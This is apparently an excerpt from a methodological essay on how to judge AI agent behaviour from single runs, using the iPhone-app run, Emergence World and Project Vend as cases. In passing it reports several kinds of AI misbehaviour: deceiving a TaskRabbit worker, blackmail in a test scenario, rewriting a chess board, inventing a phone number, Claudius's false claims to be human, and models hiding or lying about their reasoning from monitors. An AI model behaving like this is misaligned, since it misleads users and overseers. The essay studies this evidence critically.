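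Akkil and colleagues also compare how the same model behaves alongside different agents. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority around the Grok agents. A few paragraphs later, they praise the Claude agents' scholarly work in the mixed town for persisting amid a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions refer to the same ten agents. With only one town of each kind, any difference is easy to explain, and the data can't rule out the opposite explanation.

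### Whether the published run was typical

Typicality is how closely a whole run would resemble most other runs of the same configuration, whereas a rate describes only one behavior. For measures that can be ranked, such as cost or the number of interventions, a natural reference point is the median, which half of all runs exceed.

One random run is as likely to fall above the median as below it. The median lies between the lowest and highest of *n* independent runs with probability 1 − 2<sup>1−*n*</sup>, which is 50% for two runs and 97% for six, the smallest number for which it exceeds 95%. Six runs of the iPhone app project would cost about $6,000 at the price of the first, which is affordable, but they would also send Apple's reviewers five more unwanted apps.

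On average, the best of *m* random runs lies at the *m*/(*m* + 1) quantile, so the best of three lies at the 75th percentile and the best of nine at the 90th. A developer who picks a "representative" run is trying to avoid this upward bias, which is better than showing the best run. But a run can be representative in one respect and unusual in another, so readers need to know which measure guided the choice and where the run ranked on it.

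The web report gives the mixed town 352 crimes and the paper gives it 237, and neither document explains the difference. If the figures come from two runs, they are rare evidence of how much the count varies between runs. If they come from the same run, someone changed how the crimes were counted.

A 1980 experiment suggests that a clear warning may not stop readers from generalizing from a single run. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had participants read an unflattering portrait of a woman who had been on welfare for many years. They told some participants that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was highly atypical. Both groups came away with a lower opinion of welfare recipients in general than people who had not read the portrait, and the information about typicality made little difference.

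In a second experiment, participants watched an interview with a man presented as a prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal. Again, those who saw the humane version had a better opinion of prison guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, even when the researchers had said that the man they saw was not typical.

These experiments were about groups of people, on which participants probably already had opinions, so the effect may not be as strong for software. Still, they suggest that a sentence about limitations will not undo the impression left by a story about a town that burned down in four days. Writers who don't want readers to mistake a vivid run for a typical one would do better to present the other runs alongside it.

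### From "did" to "tends to"

"Claude tends to invent contact details" is a larger claim than "Claude invented contact details in 3 of 10 runs", because it also covers circumstances that nobody has tested. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examine this move from observed runs to a general tendency in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A claim that a system schemes is partly a claim about what it tends to do, and they argue that much of the evidence for it repeats the mistakes of an earlier field.

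In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams tried to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as proof that she could combine words to express a new idea. The researchers collected moments like this one, but they did not work out how often such combinations would come up by chance.

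Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was at first enthusiastic about ape language research, recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. After many hours of watching the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

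The story of Washoe and the swan has two separate problems. Somebody selected the event from thousands because it was striking, and the people around Washoe may have helped produce it. Summerfield and colleagues see both problems in a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model had hired and deceived a TaskRabbit worker to get past a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check them for further hints.

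Counting solves the first problem but not the second. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a test in which a model threatened to expose an employee's affair. They object that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under heavy pressure. Even a high frequency in such a scenario would not reveal how often the model would do this at work. The relation between the two can be written as a weighted average. If *w*(*s*) is the share of ordinary use that consists of situation *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the chance of the behavior in that situation, the overall rate is

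Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*).

Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80% of runs of one scenario and never does so elsewhere. If situations like that make up one in 10,000 uses, the overall rate is 0.008%. An experiment on one scenario measures only the rate of blackmail in that scenario, *p*(*s*). The share of uses that resemble the scenario, *w*(*s*), has to come from records of how people use the system.

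A count also needs a sound definition of the behavior. In one chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about o3, but the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which may simply be bad ones.

People who build such scenarios can fairly reply that their tests are often meant to find failures, as *Agents of Chaos* did, and that one failure is enough for that. A single act can also be good evidence of capability if it is sophisticated enough, provided that nobody mistakes luck or a mundane action for sophistication. But they and their critics largely agree that a claim about what a model tends to do needs a comparison condition and a count of how often the behavior occurs, because researchers can get a model to show almost any tendency by asking for it.

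The towns in Emergence World fail this test. The agents' instructions said that "asserting social dominance" by punching or intimidating others would restore their influence, one of the needs they had to keep up, but also that violence was criminal. Stealing credits was also illegal but possible. These instructions can explain why there was so much crime, but not why the towns differed, because every town had the same ones. Even if a hundred more Gemini towns turned out violent, that would show only that Gemini 3 Flash tends to commit crimes in a game that rewards some of them, and someone who wants to use the model in an office would learn rather little from it.

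Summerfield and colleagues think researchers can still use anecdotes, which show concretely what a model can do. They ask that each one come with a count of how often the behavior occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

### From one model to the next

Claims about direction usually rest on a sequence of attempts. If last year's model failed at a project and this year's succeeded, people conclude that agents are improving fast. The history of the C compiler follows this pattern, with each newer model getting further than the last. Such a sequence can rank the attempts, but it is harder to establish whether the models rank in the same order and how quickly they are changing.

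Suppose an older model succeeds in 30% of runs and a newer one in 60%. If each gets a single run, the chance that the old one fails and the new one succeeds is only 42% (0.7 × 0.6). The chance of the reverse is 12%, and in the remaining 46% of cases the two runs have the same result. If both models actually succeeded half the time, a quarter of all pairs would still show the old one failing and the new one succeeding, which would look like progress.

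A longer sequence of scores is better evidence of how the models rank. If three equally good models each got one run, their scores would rise from each model to the next by luck one time in six. With five models, this would happen one time in 120. So a steady climb over five generations is hard to dismiss as noise, provided that the runs were independent and the publisher did not leave out a generation that scored lower than the one before it.

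Even then, the order of the results does not show how fast agents improved. "Failed, partly worked, worked" could describe steady gains, accelerating gains, or one jump followed by nothing. A trend claim needs a quantity that means the same thing at each date, and open-ended runs rarely provide one. The newer model usually has a newer scaffold, a larger budget, and an experimenter who learned from the previous attempt, and the internet has changed since the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues warn that runs of one agent can differ more than runs of different agents do, and conclude that evaluations of this kind cannot cleanly rank models.

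Rerunning the old model now partly solves several of these problems. If the team gives the older model today's scaffold, budget and instructions, and the newer one still does better, the improvement is less likely to come from the setup. Rerunning also removes the difference in dates, but it is possible only while the old model is still available, and the results could still differ by chance. To distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 60%, with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs roughly 40 runs of each model. Those runs would cost about $80,000 in total at the price of the iPhone app run, and about $1.6 million at the price of the compiler run.

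Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. If the success rate rose from 10% to 90%, about five runs of each model would usually reveal it. Single runs of successive models are therefore most useful when a task goes from nearly impossible to nearly routine, and least useful in the long middle stretch, when each generation is somewhat better than the last and readers most want to know by how much.

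## Finding out why it happened in this run

Fifty more runs of the iPhone app project would show how often the agent makes up a phone number, but not why it made one up in the run that Kapoor and colleagues published. That question is about a single event, so most of the evidence has to come from that run. Political scientists have the same difficulty explaining wars and revolutions, and many use a method called process tracing. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier describes it as a systematic search for diagnostic evidence, chosen and analyzed in light of the investigator's hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it would probably look different under a different explanation.

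A good agent log suits this method because it records nearly every step in order. But it is so long that someone who already favors an explanation can usually find a passage that fits it. To guard against this, the method requires investigators to make their predictions before they look for passages.

### From an outcome to predictions

The work has four steps:

1. State the outcome without building a cause into it. "The agent deceived Apple to avoid asking for help" already contains a motive. "The agent entered a phone number reserved for fiction and did not ask the team for a real one" does not.
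2. Write at least two rival explanations, each as a chain of steps from cause to outcome.
3. For each step, write down what the record should contain if that explanation is true, and what it should contain if a rival is true.
4. Read the record and grade each piece of evidence by how well it separates the rivals.

Collier adds that starting with a plain timeline often helps, since nobody can explain events they have described badly. An investigator who has already read the log should say so and look for predictions about parts they haven't examined.

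Three explanations of the phone number seem worth testing:

- Framing. The researchers told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. At Apple's form, the agent noticed that it had no phone number, considered asking, decided that asking would cost too much, and made one up.
- Habit. The agent treated the form as a set of fields to fill. It put a sample number in the phone field, as programmers do in test data, and never considered asking.
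- Lost memory. The agent had received a number, or knew that it could ask for missing details, but this information had dropped out of the text it was working from by the time it reached the form.

Each chain leads to different predictions about the log.

| Where to look | Framing | Habit | Lost memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the agent entered the number | Signs that it noticed the gap and weighed the cost of asking | The number goes in with the other fields, without comment | A failed search for the number, or no sign that it knew it could ask |
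| The text the model received at that step | Includes the rule about requests for help | May or may not include the rule | Lacks something that the agent had received earlier |
| Other details the team had not supplied | Made up where the only alternative was to ask | Made up even where the agent could have found the answer itself | Made up only where earlier information had gone missing |

### Four tests

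In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four ways evidence can test an explanation. Collier, following Andrew Bennett, sorts these tests by whether an explanation must pass to be true and whether passing is enough to establish it.

| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | It becomes slightly more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible |
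| Hoop | Yes | No | It stays in contention | It is out |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | It is confirmed | It becomes somewhat less plausible |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, dies from a blow to the head. Someone has drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. The main suspect, Simpson, had a possible weapon, so he passes one hoop test. But only a member of Straker's household could have put opium in the curry, so Simpson fails another. The curry is also a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the chain of events began in the household. The dog did nothing in the night, which is a straw in the wind because it suggests that the dog knew the visitor.

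Holmes concludes that the horse killed Straker, who had been trying to injure it. The case against the horse rests mostly on straw-in-the-wind evidence, which is suggestive but not decisive. It is strong because hoop tests have eliminated the other suspects. Collier notes that doubly decisive results, which confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others, usually come from combining tests in this way. A single piece of evidence rarely does both.

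### The tests as likelihood ratios

Real evidence is seldom strictly necessary or sufficient, so some methodologists replace those words with probabilities. For two rival explanations *A* and *B* and a piece of evidence *E*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence favors one explanation only slightly, if at all.

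Suppose an investigator gives framing and habit a 50% chance each and ignores lost memory for now. (All the probabilities about the phone number in this section are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) A smoking gun for framing would be a line in the log, just before the agent enters the number, where the agent writes that asking would count against it. Agents don't write everything down, so the probability of finding that line might be only 0.30 even if framing was the cause. If habit was the cause, it might be 0.01.

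A hoop test for framing is whether the agent noticed that it lacked a real number, because it could not have decided against asking without noticing. If it searched its files for the number or mentioned the gap in its notes, that would be a sign that it noticed. Suppose the probability of finding such a sign is 0.95 under framing and 0.40 under habit.

| What the investigator finds | Probability under framing | Probability under habit | Framing, starting from 50% |
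|---|---|---|---|
| A line about the cost of asking | 0.30 | 0.01 | 97% |
| No such line | 0.70 | 0.99 | 41% |
| Some sign that the agent noticed the gap | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% |
| No such sign | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8% |

Passing the smoking gun test can strongly support framing as the explanation, but failing it is only weak evidence against framing. The hoop test is more useful for ruling framing out, since passing it adds little support. An investigator should not multiply the results as if the two tests were independent, because a line about the drawbacks of asking is also a sign that the agent noticed the gap.

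### How hard each test was

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that how much passing a hoop test supports a hypothesis, and how much failing a smoking gun test counts against it, depend on how common the evidence is in general. Textbook accounts often treat both results as almost no evidence.

One of his examples is the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If this is true, women there should have fairly high literacy and life expectancy. Such levels were unusual for an Indian state at the time of the research he draws on, so passing the test gave the claim real support. In the phone number case, "the agent had access to Apple's form" is a hoop test that every explanation passes, so it supports none of them.

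The same reasoning makes some smoking gun tests easy to pass, and failing an easy one counts heavily against the explanation being tested. If the agent mentioned the rule about help at almost every other point where it could have asked the team something, its silence about the rule at the phone field would count heavily against framing, but that silence would mean little if it hardly ever mentioned the rule.

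Mahoney also argues that many pieces of weak evidence can together support an explanation, because a false explanation may pass one straw-in-the-wind test by luck but is unlikely to pass many. Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable under one explanation as under its rival, together favor the first explanation by 32 to 1. But evidence in an agent's log is often not independent. An agent that writes a mistaken belief into its memory file reads it again in the next session and may repeat it for days, and ten such repetitions count as one piece of evidence.

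He also points out that each rival explanation usually needs its own tests. Confirming the predictions of the framing explanation does not show whether the predictions of the habit explanation also hold.

Mahoney recommends connecting a cause to an outcome by working through the steps between them. If the penalty for asking was necessary for the agent's decision not to ask, and that decision was necessary for the invented number, then the penalty was necessary for the invented number. Each link is easier to judge than the whole chain, but the conclusion depends on a sound generalization at every link. Medical examiners have such generalizations about knife wounds and blood loss. Few exist for language models, and nobody has a law connecting a written sentence to the next action. Most evidence about an agent's motives can therefore make an explanation more or less likely but cannot settle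 it. Evidence about the software can be much stronger. If the scaffold had cut the rule about help from the text it sent to the model, and nothing else in that text reflected the rule, the model could not have been following it at that step.

### Where the method is weak

The most common objection, that the probabilities are subjective, is fair because the result can depend on a guess. If the line about the cost of asking had a probability of 0.05 under habit instead of 0.01, finding it would raise the probability of framing to 86% rather than 97%. At 0.15, framing would rise only to 67%.

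Leaving out the numbers does not remove the problem. Collier shows that the same clue can be a hoop test or a straw-in-the-wind test depending on what the investigator assumes. Simpson's timid manner rules him out if timid men never strike savage blows, but only makes his guilt less likely if they occasionally do. With numbers, readers can at least see the assumption and replace it with their own, and if the conclusion holds across a wide range of values, the exact choice matters little.

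An investigator can replace some of the guesses with counts from the agent's log. For example, they could count how often the agent mentions the rule about help at steps where asking for help was never an issue. If it does so at 40 of 400 such steps, the probability of a stray mention is closer to 0.10 than to 0.01, and finding the line would raise the probability of the framing explanation only to 75%.

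The arithmetic also assumes that exactly one of the explanations is true, but more than one could be. The agent could have produced the number out of habit, while the penalty discouraged it from checking the number with the team. One remedy is to replace the explanations with mutually exclusive answers to a single question, such as whether the agent would have asked the team or made up a number anyway if there had been no penalty. Rerunning the agent from a saved state without the penalty is a more direct way to choose between those answers.

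The list of rival explanations may also be incomplete, and elimination works only if the true explanation is on the list. An investigator can allow for this by reserving some probability for causes nobody has thought of. Suppose framing and habit start at 40% each and "something else" at 20%, and that the line about the cost of asking would appear with probability 0.05 if the cause were something else. Finding the line then raises the probability of framing to 90%, compared with 97% when the investigator considered only framing and habit.

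### What the public record shows about the phone number

Kapoor and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In their paper, they suggest that the framing may have encouraged the agent to keep visible requests for help to a minimum. In a footnote to their essay, they write that it is hard to be sure, but that one reason could be that the agent knew it was being evaluated. An agent might make up a phone number because asking for help is penalized, or because it assumes that nobody will call a number given in a test. In the second case, it might make up the number even if there were no penalty for asking.

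According to the essay, the researchers used the framing because they feared that without it the agent would avoid asking for help even when it should. If they were right, removing the framing would instead make invented details more common.

Their accounts contain several facts that bear on the rivals, and most of them turn out to be weak evidence:

- The number was of a kind reserved for fiction. This slightly favors habit, since such numbers are common in sample data. But an agent that wanted to avoid asking might also choose one, so as not to give Apple a stranger's number. Reasonable values might be 0.6 under habit and 0.4 under framing.
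- The agent asked for help when it could not find the login details. This might seem to refute framing, but the two situations differ. The agent could not continue without a way to log in, whereas the form accepted a made-up number. Framing and habit both predict that it would ask in the first situation and not in the second.
- After a team member offered to help with the login, the agent found a stored access key and did not need the offer. Framing makes this slightly more likely, perhaps 0.5 against 0.4, because the agent would want to use as little help as possible. But the key may also have been the easiest route.

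Together, these values lower the probability of framing from 50% to about 45%, so the public facts barely distinguish it from habit. The evidence supports little more than the researchers' "may have."

Lost memory looks less likely than either of the other explanations. The researchers fault the agent for not asking for the right number, which suggests that they never gave it one to forget. It could have forgotten that it was allowed to ask, but it filled in the form within the first 45 minutes of a ten-day run, when it had little history to lose.

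The paper is unclear about when the agent asked for credentials. It states that the agent asked for them before it asked for the phone number, but also that solving the credentials problem let the agent *resume* monitoring, which began only after it had submitted the form. The first statement may refer to a different request, since a person also had to log in to the developer account at some point. The order matters because if the agent had already lost its login details before reaching the form, its memory would have been failing from the start, and the third explanation would be more plausible.

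The released logs can help explain why the agent entered the number, but the dry runs cannot, because they never reached Apple's form. A reader should find the step where the agent entered the number, check what text the model had received by then, and look at the steps just before. They should also check the rest of the form, which asks for a contact's name, and whether the agent ever told the team about the number. Timestamps would settle the order of events. The researchers warn that their own reading of the logs is incomplete, so the logs may contain other invented details, which would favor habit as the explanation.

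### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

For some events, the record doesn't support any explanation well. A well-known example comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase, about a month that spring in which the shop lost money. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius, chose products, set prices, and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes, and it paid Andon Labs for physical work such as restocking.

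Some of Claudius's failures are fairly easy to trace. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed that it was a problem and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. One explanation is that it did not understand how much the discounts cost. If so, it should have stopped once somebody explained the problem, so this explanation fails a hoop test, or at least a strong straw-in-the-wind test. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This fits the evidence, but so does the possibility that Claudius forgot its decision. Forgetting would be much less likely if its notes still contained the decision when a customer next asked for a discount.

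The stranger episode began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. On the morning of 1 April, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model could not do this, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

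Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

| Possible cause | What fits | What does not fit, or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An April Fool's joke by the agent | The episode ended after Claudius noticed the date | It began the day before, and nothing in the account suggests a joke at that point |
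| A misleading setup | Claudius believed it was using email when it was using Slack, and Anthropic concedes that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive | The arrangement was not new that day, so it does not explain the timing unless Claudius had only just discovered it |
| An early error that grew | Each false claim followed a challenge to an earlier one, and made it more elaborate | It does not explain why Claudius invented Sarah |
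| Too long a history for the model to handle | The shop had been running for weeks | Similar breakdowns in a simulated shop did not line up with a full memory |

The last row draws on *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an Andon Labs test in which models run a simulated vending business over a long period. Some runs collapsed into strange behavior, but the collapses had no clear connection to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up. This is only weak evidence, because the setting was different and a long history might cause trouble before the window is full.

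The third explanation best fits the sequence of events. Language models continue the text in front of them, so one invented detail can make the next more likely. This explains why the episode escalated but not why it started, and the date may explain why it ended. The start, escalation and end could have had separate causes, so a single explanation for all three would probably be wrong.

Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the confusion or exactly how Claudius recovered. It also declined to predict, from this one example, an economy full of agents with "Blade Runner-esque identity crises". It did conclude that the episode illustrates how unpredictable these models can be in long-context settings. The episode supports the claim about unpredictability well, since nobody expected what happened. The mention of long contexts suggests that context length may have been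 a cause, but the episode does not establish that Claudius would have been steadier on its first day.

### The agent's own words as testimony

Claudius gave a clear but false account of why it had believed it was a person. Employees could tell it was false because they knew that the meeting had not taken place. With the phone number, there may be no outside record to check the agent's account against, and the most informative part of the log may be what the agent wrote to itself. It is therefore important to know how far to trust such writing.

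Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. They also keep notes, and they answer questions afterwards about why they did something. Of these, the reasoning is the best evidence of a cause, because the model had it as input when it chose the action. The notes and later answers may be reconstructions.

A model's reasoning can still leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a model's answer changed with the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was often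 longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show that a model's reasoning is candid.

Later work found limits to this problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints so hard to use that a model had to work through several steps to benefit from them. The models then revealed what they were doing, because they needed to write out the steps to do it. The researchers distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only justifies an answer it could have reached anyway.

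Asking the agent afterwards is riskier. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) extended the hint experiments by asking models directly about the unusual material in their prompts. Models denied relying on hints even when they had permission to use them and the experiment showed that they had. If the CRUX team had asked its agent why it made up the number, the answer would have been weak evidence for any explanation.

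These experiments used short questions and different models from the one in the app run, so the percentages do not carry over, but the distinction between kinds of reasoning probably does. To lose less time waiting for Apple, the agent had to plan a new division of work, so its written plan probably reflects what drove the change. Entering a phone number takes no planning, so the penalty for asking could have influenced the agent without the agent mentioning it.

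For Claude models of this generation, Anthropic's API normally returns a summary of the reasoning, written by a separate model, instead of the full text. A passing remark about the downside of asking could disappear in the summary, so readers of such a log should first find out whether it contains the summary or the full text.

This changes how strong the two tests for framing are. A line about the downside of asking would still be strong evidence, provided that such lines are rare elsewhere in the log. Finding no sign that the agent had noticed the missing number was supposed to nearly rule out framing, because the assumed probability of finding no sign under framing was only 0.05. If models often notice things without writing them down, a fairer value might be 0.40. Finding no sign would then lower the probability of framing from 50% to 40%, not to 8%, which would make this a straw-in-the-wind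 test instead of a hoop test.

The agent's actions are less exposed to this weakness than its words. If the log shows that the agent searched its files for a phone number just before making one up, then it had noticed the number was missing, even if its reasoning doesn't mention that. This would be strong evidence against the version of the habit explanation in which the agent filled the field without thinking, but it wouldn't show why the agent didn't ask for the number after searching.

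## Running an experiment inside one run

Rerunning the iPhone app agent without the rule about asking for help would test more directly than reading its logs why it made up a phone number. Experiments usually compare groups, which a single run doesn't have, but psychologists and doctors have long experimented on one person at a time by turning a treatment on and off and comparing how the person does in each period.

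### Designs for a single subject

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, asked a panel of specialists to write standards for such experiments. The panel's report, *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010), covers the first three designs in the table, and the fourth comes from medicine.

| Design | What the researcher does | When it suits |
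|---|---|---|
| Reversal (ABAB) | Measures the subject without the treatment (A), with it (B), without it again, and with it again | The effect fades when the treatment stops |
| Multiple baseline | Starts the treatment at different times for several people, settings or behaviors | The effect lasts, so nobody can reverse it |
| Alternating treatments | Switches between conditions in quick succession, for example from day to day | Effects appear and fade quickly |
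| N-of-1 trial | Gives one patient a drug and a placebo in random order over several periods, ideally without the patient or doctor knowing which is which | The illness is stable and the drug soon leaves the body |

The simplest comparison, one period without the treatment and one with it, is weak because something else may have changed at the same time. Kratochwill and colleagues call this threat "history" and consider it the most important one for any study that follows a subject over time. Starting and stopping the treatment repeatedly makes a coincidence much less likely, because an outside event would have to arrive at every start and leave at every stop.

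The standards require at least three attempts to demonstrate the effect, at three different points in time. An ABAB design has three, because the outcome should change when the treatment starts, change back when it stops, and change again when it restarts. An ABA design has only two, so it does not qualify. A multiple-baseline design needs at least three staggered starts. To meet the standards without reservations, each phase of either design needs at least five measurements, and a second assessor has to check at least a fifth of the data.

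These numbers are conventions. Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule of three demonstrations has no formal basis, and CEC-DR (2021), the research division of an American association for special education, objects to requiring five measurements per phase in multiple-baseline designs. With five measurements in each of its four phases, an ABAB experiment that measures once a day would take 20 days, twice as long as the iPhone app run. An experiment on an agent therefore usually has to measure something that happens more than once a day.

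### What a long-running agent does to the assumptions

All these designs work best with a stable baseline, meaning the outcome would have continued much as before without the intervention. Agents often change on their own. In the app run, the running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour because the agent reorganized its own checks. If the team had installed a cheaper way of checking that same afternoon, the saving would have looked like the new tool's effect in a before-and-after comparison.

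People also tend to intervene when things are going badly. If a team adds a tool after an unusually bad day, the next day will probably be better whether or not the tool works. This is regression toward the mean, and measuring repeatedly before the change is the best protection against it.

The reversal design also needs an effect that wears off, which is doubtful when the agent keeps memory files. Anthropic explained that Claudius kept notes in the first phase of Project Vend because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window. If a new tool showed Claudius what each item cost the shop, and Claudius copied those costs into its notes, it would still have them after the experimenter removed the tool. The second period without the tool would then look like the period with it, and a useful tool would appear to have no effect.

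Carry-over can also make a tool look better than it is. After the tool is removed, the notes might still tell Claudius to check it before every sale, and Claudius might waste time looking for it. Performance would then be worse than in the original baseline.

The state an agent inherits from earlier work can greatly affect its results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites the ChainSWE benchmark, in which coding agents repair a series of faults in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when the experimenters reset the software to a correct state before each repair, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the state earlier repairs had left.

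Unlike a doctor treating a patient, an experimenter can partly address this by restoring the agent's notes to an earlier version. But the customers would still remember their discounts, and orders placed in the meantime would still be on their way. The notes would then no longer match the state of the shop, and that mismatch alone might make the agent behave oddly.

A multiple-baseline design tests a change without having to withdraw it. By the end of 2025, Claudius had shops in San Francisco, New York and London. An experimenter could have introduced the cost display in one city at a time, two weeks apart. If sales below cost fell in each city only after the display arrived there, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. The design fails if the shops share information, because a lesson learned in San Francisco would then reach London before the display does.

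Staggering can also work across behaviors. *Single case designs*, a textbook chapter with examples from speech therapy, describes comparing the outcome a treatment targets with a control outcome in the same person. The cost display should make Claudius sell below cost less often but should not improve its estimates of delivery times. If both improve on the same day, something else, such as the model, has probably changed.

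Alternating treatments suit work made up of many short sessions. The agents that wrote the C compiler went through nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with no memory of the others, so Carlini could have given an extra tool to a random half. Effects would still have spread between sessions through the shared code, since a bug fixed with the tool stays fixed in later sessions. He would therefore have needed to measure an outcome within each session, such as how long an agent took to make one failing test pass.

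### Letting chance choose the days

Kratochwill and colleagues noted in 2010 that randomization was still rare in single-case experiments. Randomization is easy with an agent, and it removes the need for a stable baseline.

In a hypothetical eight-day run, an AI agent operates a shop. Before the run, the experimenter picks four of the days at random, and the agent has the cost display only on those days. The experimenter also chooses the outcome to measure before the run, which is the number of items sold below cost.

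| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost display | off | on | on | off | on | off | off | on |
| Items sold below cost | 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The agent sold an average of 4.5 items below cost on days with the display and 8.5 on days without it, a difference of 4. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose four days out of eight, and the draw made each equally likely. If the display had no effect of any kind, the eight daily counts would have been the same whichever days the experimenter had drawn. So the experimenter can keep the counts fixed and calculate the difference for each of the 70 possible draws.

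Only the actual draw gives a reduction as large as 4. The one-sided *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to the display if the display has no effect, is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the smallest one-sided *p*-value that an eight-day experiment of this kind can give. A two-sided test, which also counts an equally large increase, gives 2/70, or about 0.029.

With so few days, small changes in the data can make the result non-significant. If the agent had sold 6 items below cost on day 6 and 7 on day 8, the one-sided p-value would double to 0.029. Another change of the same size would raise it to 4/70, or 0.057, above the customary 5% limit. If the experimenter instead tossed a coin within each of four pairs of days, there would be only 16 possible assignments, so the p-value could never be lower than 0.0625.

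A steady drift in the environment does not invalidate the calculation, because the eight numbers already include the drift and the days with the display were chosen at random. In 2 of the 70 possible draws, those four days all fall in the first half or all in the second, which would make the result hard to interpret. The experimenter can exclude these two draws in advance, which raises the smallest possible *p*-value slightly, to 1/68.

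Carry-over cannot cause a false alarm here either, because a display with no effect of any kind has nothing to carry over. But it can change what the result means. If sales were low on days without the display only because the notes referred to a missing tool, then switching the display on and off did affect sales, but the shop may be no better off than one that never had it.

So a low value is good evidence that the display made a difference in this run. The evidence is weaker if the experimenter tried several outcomes and reported the best one. If the display has no effect and the experimenter tests ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches 1/70 is about 13%.

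The result is very weak evidence about other shops or other runs, whose agents may take different paths. To generalize from studies of individual people, the What Works Clearinghouse summarizes single-case research on a treatment only if at least five studies meet its standards, at least three separate teams did them, and they include at least 20 cases in total.

### Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) is a before-and-after comparison with no reversal. The shop lost money in the first phase. In the second, Claudius got much better at finding products, setting prices and completing sales, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic made so many changes that the improvement can be attributed only to all of them together. It also says there was no completely clean line between the two phases, because it kept adjusting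 the system throughout.

| What changed | What Anthropic reports | What complicates the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 | Better ordinary business dealings | New instructions and tools |
| A procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer | Higher prices and longer but more realistic waits; one of the most effective changes | The procedure relied on better research tools |
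| A manager agent named Seymour Cash | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits | Better prompts and less persistent customers |
| A second agent, Clothius, for custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit | The agents divided the work, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine |

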